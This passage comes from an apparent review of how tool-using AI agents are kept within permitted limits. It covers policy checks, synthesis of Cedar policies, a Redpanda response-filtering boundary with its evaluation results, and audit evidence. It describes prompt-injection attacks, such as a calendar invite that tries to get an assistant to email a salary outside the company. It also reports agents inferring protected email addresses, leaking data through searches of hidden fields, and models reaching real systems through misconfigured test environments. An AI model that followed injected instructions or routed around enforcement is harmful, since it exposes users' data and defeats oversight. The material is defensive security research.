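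The last condition depends on where the check sits. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions, using a calendar assistant that reads an invitation with a hidden request to email the user's salary to an outsider. A check beside the model can take the user's task into account, but a sub-agent that calls the email tool by another route avoids it. A check at the email service examines every message but receives only a valid token and an outside address, so it cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted. Surapani and colleagues recommend layering several checks because no single position has both the context and full control.

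### Whether the policy matches the owner's intent

A solver can check a policy only against a property that somebody has written down. A memory overrun is a bug whatever the program is for, and it may make itself obvious by causing a crash. But if one user can read another's record, that is a fault only if the owner did not intend it.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, try to establish the intention before anyone writes the policy. A language model divides the written requirements into small conditions, and a person or another model approves each one. Ordinary software then combines the approved conditions into a floor *F*, the requests that the policy must permit, and a ceiling *C*, which it must not exceed. A policy *P* passes if

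*F* ⊆ *A*(*P*) ⊆ *C*,

where *A*(*P*) is the set of requests it permits. A model drafts the policy, and the solver returns a counterexample each time a draft fails. The floor makes "sufficient" checkable and the ceiling does the same for "not too much", though any policy between the two is acceptable, so the result need not be the smallest.

The approval step catches mistakes that the solver cannot. In one example, a musician wants to let her band download her album. If the software gives some users the role "band member", members of any band can download it. The rule has to link the album to its own band. Both versions are valid Cedar, and only a reviewer who knows what the musician meant can reject the first.

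AutoCedar's policy matched the reference policy in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. On requests drawn from healthcare, education and conference-management requirements, AutoCedar decided 268 of 316 correctly, while direct generation decided 109 correctly. Reviewing the intention first greatly improved the results, but about one policy in nine still differed from the reference, and a model acting as reviewer may misread a requirement in the same way as the model that wrote the condition.

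### *If Agents Were Angels*

Most of the enforcement points described so far check a call before it runs. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, built one that also controls what comes back. They work for Redpanda Data, and their prototype is a simplified version of the company's own system. When an agent asks Jira, a program for tracking work, for a list of issues, the boundary acts in four steps:

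1. It selects a policy using an identity that the platform attaches and the agent cannot change.
2. It refuses the call, holds it for somebody's decision, or permits it.
3. It narrows a permitted request, for instance to one team's issues and at most 100 records.
4. It removes forbidden records and fields from the response, and masks items such as passwords in the remaining text, before the model reads any of it.

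The data's owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do. The agent's builder can add a second policy, which can only tighten those limits. Suppose the owner allows the fields in *F*₁ and up to *n* records, and the builder allows the fields in *F*₂ and up to 100 records. The agent then receives the fields in *F*₁ ∩ *F*₂ and at most min(*n*, 100) records.

Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules does not affect the outcome, that adding a restriction never gives an agent more, and that the builder's policy never exceeds the owner's. The proofs depend on five conditions:

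- Every call and response passes through the boundary, and the agent cannot fake its identity.
- The boundary refuses any call that no owner's rule permits, and the policies stay fixed while it decides.
- It applies both the agent's search filter and the policy's, or refuses the search.
- When it removes a field from an update, the stored value stays as it was.
- A held call reaches the service only after an authorised decision about exactly that call.

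The first condition assumes away the second of the four questions, so whoever installs the boundary has to establish it separately.

Millstone and colleagues checked that the code follows the mathematics by deliberately breaking the code, and their tests caught all 23 of the changes that altered its behaviour. They then ran 71 tasks on simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, a similar product, with two Claude and two GPT-5 models, making 3,621 runs across all configurations. The table gives the results for the main configurations. A language model judged the results in the last two rows.

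| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task done | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done without a leak or failure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

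The prompt rules made the agents disclose less in their answers but hardly reduced the data they received. Some tasks shared a scenario. When each scenario had equal weight, adding the boundary to the prompt rules cut security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Millstone and colleagues also tested one of the models with a second model reviewing the agent's messages. Security failures still occurred in 58.6% of runs because the review came after the agent had read the data or made the change.

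Part of the fall in completed tasks was intentional. The policy was meant to refuse ten tasks and hold two, and none of those twelve counted as completed. On the 54 tasks where the boundary was meant to narrow the exchange, the agents did what the user asked 71.7% of the time.

Some information leaked even though the boundary worked as designed. In four of the 1,065 runs with the full boundary, the answer contained an email address that the model had never received. The agent had worked it out from the person's name and the company's usual address format. In another run, the boundary hid an email field but still let the agent search it, and the agent reported two matches for `@partner` and then one each for `yara` and `singh`. Coarser counts or a limit on the number of searches might help, but Millstone and colleagues tested neither.

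Their own simulation also broke the third condition. In 116 runs of the main comparison, it mishandled the combined search filter, and in 65 of those it searched more widely than it should have. Leaving those runs out changed the reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points. Still, the fault shows that a condition of a valid proof can fail unnoticed, even in a controlled experiment.

Other limits affect how far the results apply to real use. The prototype did not connect to live services or MCP servers, could not resume a call after approval, and did not limit totals across several calls. The boundary also needs the format of each response to remove a field from it. Millstone and colleagues cite a survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers declared a response format. They add that no static check can repair an owner's policy that is valid but mistaken.

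### Replacing the model with an attacker

In 20 of those tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker who could change tactics after each reply. Security failures occurred in 74.9% of runs with prompt rules alone and 0.9% with the boundary. The attacker still had to persuade another model to act, so the test did not cover calls the agent could have made but refused.

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gets the model to attempt a harmful action, and *q* the chance that the limits let the attempt through. Then

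attack success rate = *p* × *q*.

If *p* is 0.2%, the attack success rate cannot exceed 0.2%, even if the limits block nothing (*q* is 100%). So when a model usually refuses, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the limits work. The aiAuthZ test had this problem, because both models resisted every attack even without aiAuthZ.

Removing the model sets *p* to 1 and leaves *q* to measure. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* test did this for a single inserted call per run. A fuller test would replace the model with a program that has everything the agent has, including its files, credentials and network access. The tester could proceed as follows:

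1. List every tool, including those hidden from the model, and every credential and address that the program can reach.
2. Call each tool with values on both sides of each rule, such as £500 and £501, or a listed and an unlisted supplier.
3. Try to reach the same services without the enforcement point.
4. Compare what succeeded with what the policy permits. Anything extra is a gap in enforcement, and anything missing is a wrongful refusal.
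5. Repeat with sequences of calls.

The number of tool-call sequences to test grows quickly with their length. With 40 tools, there are 1,600 ordered pairs but about 102 million sequences of five calls, before counting different arguments. Testers could try every pair, then concentrate on longer sequences that read private data and later send something. Surapani and colleagues suggest checking a simplified, finite-state model of the workflow for any path on which a tool call bypasses the enforcement point. This check covers every path in the model but will miss any route the model leaves out.

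These tests need an isolated environment with fake money and data. AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that misconfigured test environments had let models reach real systems, so the tester should check the environment's own limits with harmless requests before starting the attack.

### Credentials and combinations

When a credential permits more than the policy does, only the enforcement point stops the agent from using the extra access. In the GitHub example, if the policy permitted only the two pairs the task needed, the enforcement point alone would block the other 1,198 that the token permits.

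The owner can find this excess authority by listing what each credential permits and subtracting what the policy permits. The list should include credentials the agent was meant to use and any others it could find, as happened at PocketOS.

It is harder to check that permitted actions are harmless in combination, particularly with several agents. Suppose one agent writes to a queue of support tickets, and another reads the queue and can approve access to payroll. An attacker who hijacks the first agent might get payroll access through the second, even though neither agent's permissions look alarming on their own.

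*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a map for finding such cases. The map has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the map manageable, the owner sets a threshold and keeps only the arrows between agents whose permissions reach far enough across the organisation or into sensitive enough data. Software then searches along the arrows for dangerous combinations. The map includes influence that may never occur, so it is better for choosing what to investigate than for measuring risk.

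Surapani and colleagues assessed ten families of mechanisms on how well they limit what an agent can learn by combining permitted results, and rated none above partial coverage.

### What an auditor could collect

Under NIST's assessment procedure for AC-6, in SP 800-53A, assessors determine whether an organisation allows only the access that assigned tasks require. They can examine documents such as lists of access rights, interview the people who define those rights, and test the mechanisms that enforce them. Under ETSI's provision, an assessor can look for a functional reason for each permission and a risk assessment, but the provision does not itself call for an attempt to break the limit. NIST's procedure is more demanding if the assessor carries out the tests. An assessor who relies on documents and interviews could accept a list of permissions without discovering that the agent can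 exceed them.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of tools, credentials and network access | Authority that nobody knew the agent had | Credentials in places nobody searched |
| Report of unused permissions | Permissions to consider removing | Needs that arise once a year |
| Log of refused calls | Attempted attacks, and rules that obstruct work | Harmful calls that the policy permits |
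| Attack tests without the model | Gaps in enforcement | Lies or bad advice in permitted messages |
| The same tests after each change | Gaps opened by a new tool, rule or credential | Changes that a supplier has not announced |

An auditor can also test whether a permission is necessary, as SkillScope does for actions in a skill. The auditor removes the permission in a copy of the system and repeats the agent's ordinary tasks. If every task still succeeds, the permission is probably unnecessary.

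Repeating the tests matters because a policy's effect can change while its text stays the same. In an example from *Cedar*, a rule permits a group of actions on a code repository. If a developer later adds an action to the group, the rule permits that action too. A tool's publisher can also change what the tool does without updating its description. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording each tool's version and reviewing the policy when the version changes.

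To check the limits, the system's owner would log each call the agent makes, along with the user's task, the authority given to the agent, the arguments, the rule that decided the outcome, and the content that influenced the request. The agent must not be able to alter the log, or an attacker could use it to erase the evidence. The log will contain private information, so the owner must also restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

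Their pre-deployment checklist has eight questions, each to be answered with a policy, a log or a test result. They believe most organisations would struggle with two of them. One is whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its purpose, as the refund rule might. The other is whether two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires.

### Wrongful refusals, interruptions and delay

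A system that refuses every call would score perfectly on attack tests. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, many of them preprints, write that studies almost always omit the rate at which a system refuses legitimate calls. There are exceptions, such as *Ajar*, which counted the tasks in which Progent permitted every call the agent needed. More often, researchers report how many tasks the agent completed. That number doesn't separate failures caused by wrongful refusals from those caused by the model's own mistakes, and it hides refusals that the agent worked around.

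Even a low rate of wrongful refusals adds up over a long task. If an enforcement point wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls, independently of one another, a task with 20 calls has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one wrongful refusal. Measuring such a low rate takes many ordinary tasks. Millstone and colleagues had only five tasks that the boundary was supposed to leave unchanged, and they acknowledge that this is too few. If five independent tasks had no wrongful refusals, the true share of tasks with at least one could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that this share is below 1% would take about 300 tasks without a wrongful refusal.

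Researchers could measure the burden on users by counting approval requests per task and timing each one. They should also plant some dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Surapani and colleagues propose that each request show the action, its arguments and the sources that led to it, and let the user narrow the action as well as approve or refuse it. The added detail gives the user a better basis for deciding but takes longer to read.

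How long a check takes depends on what the enforcement point has to work out. *Cedar* reports median decision times of 4 to 5 microseconds for a document-sharing app and about 11 microseconds for a code-hosting app, with all the data already in memory. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checking the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, checking 200 calls would add 20 seconds to a task.

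An owner could save time by skipping the full check for calls that look harmless or by reusing earlier decisions. An attacker could exploit either shortcut, for example by making a harmful call resemble a routine one. An attacker could also delay legitimate work by sending many borderline calls that need the full check.
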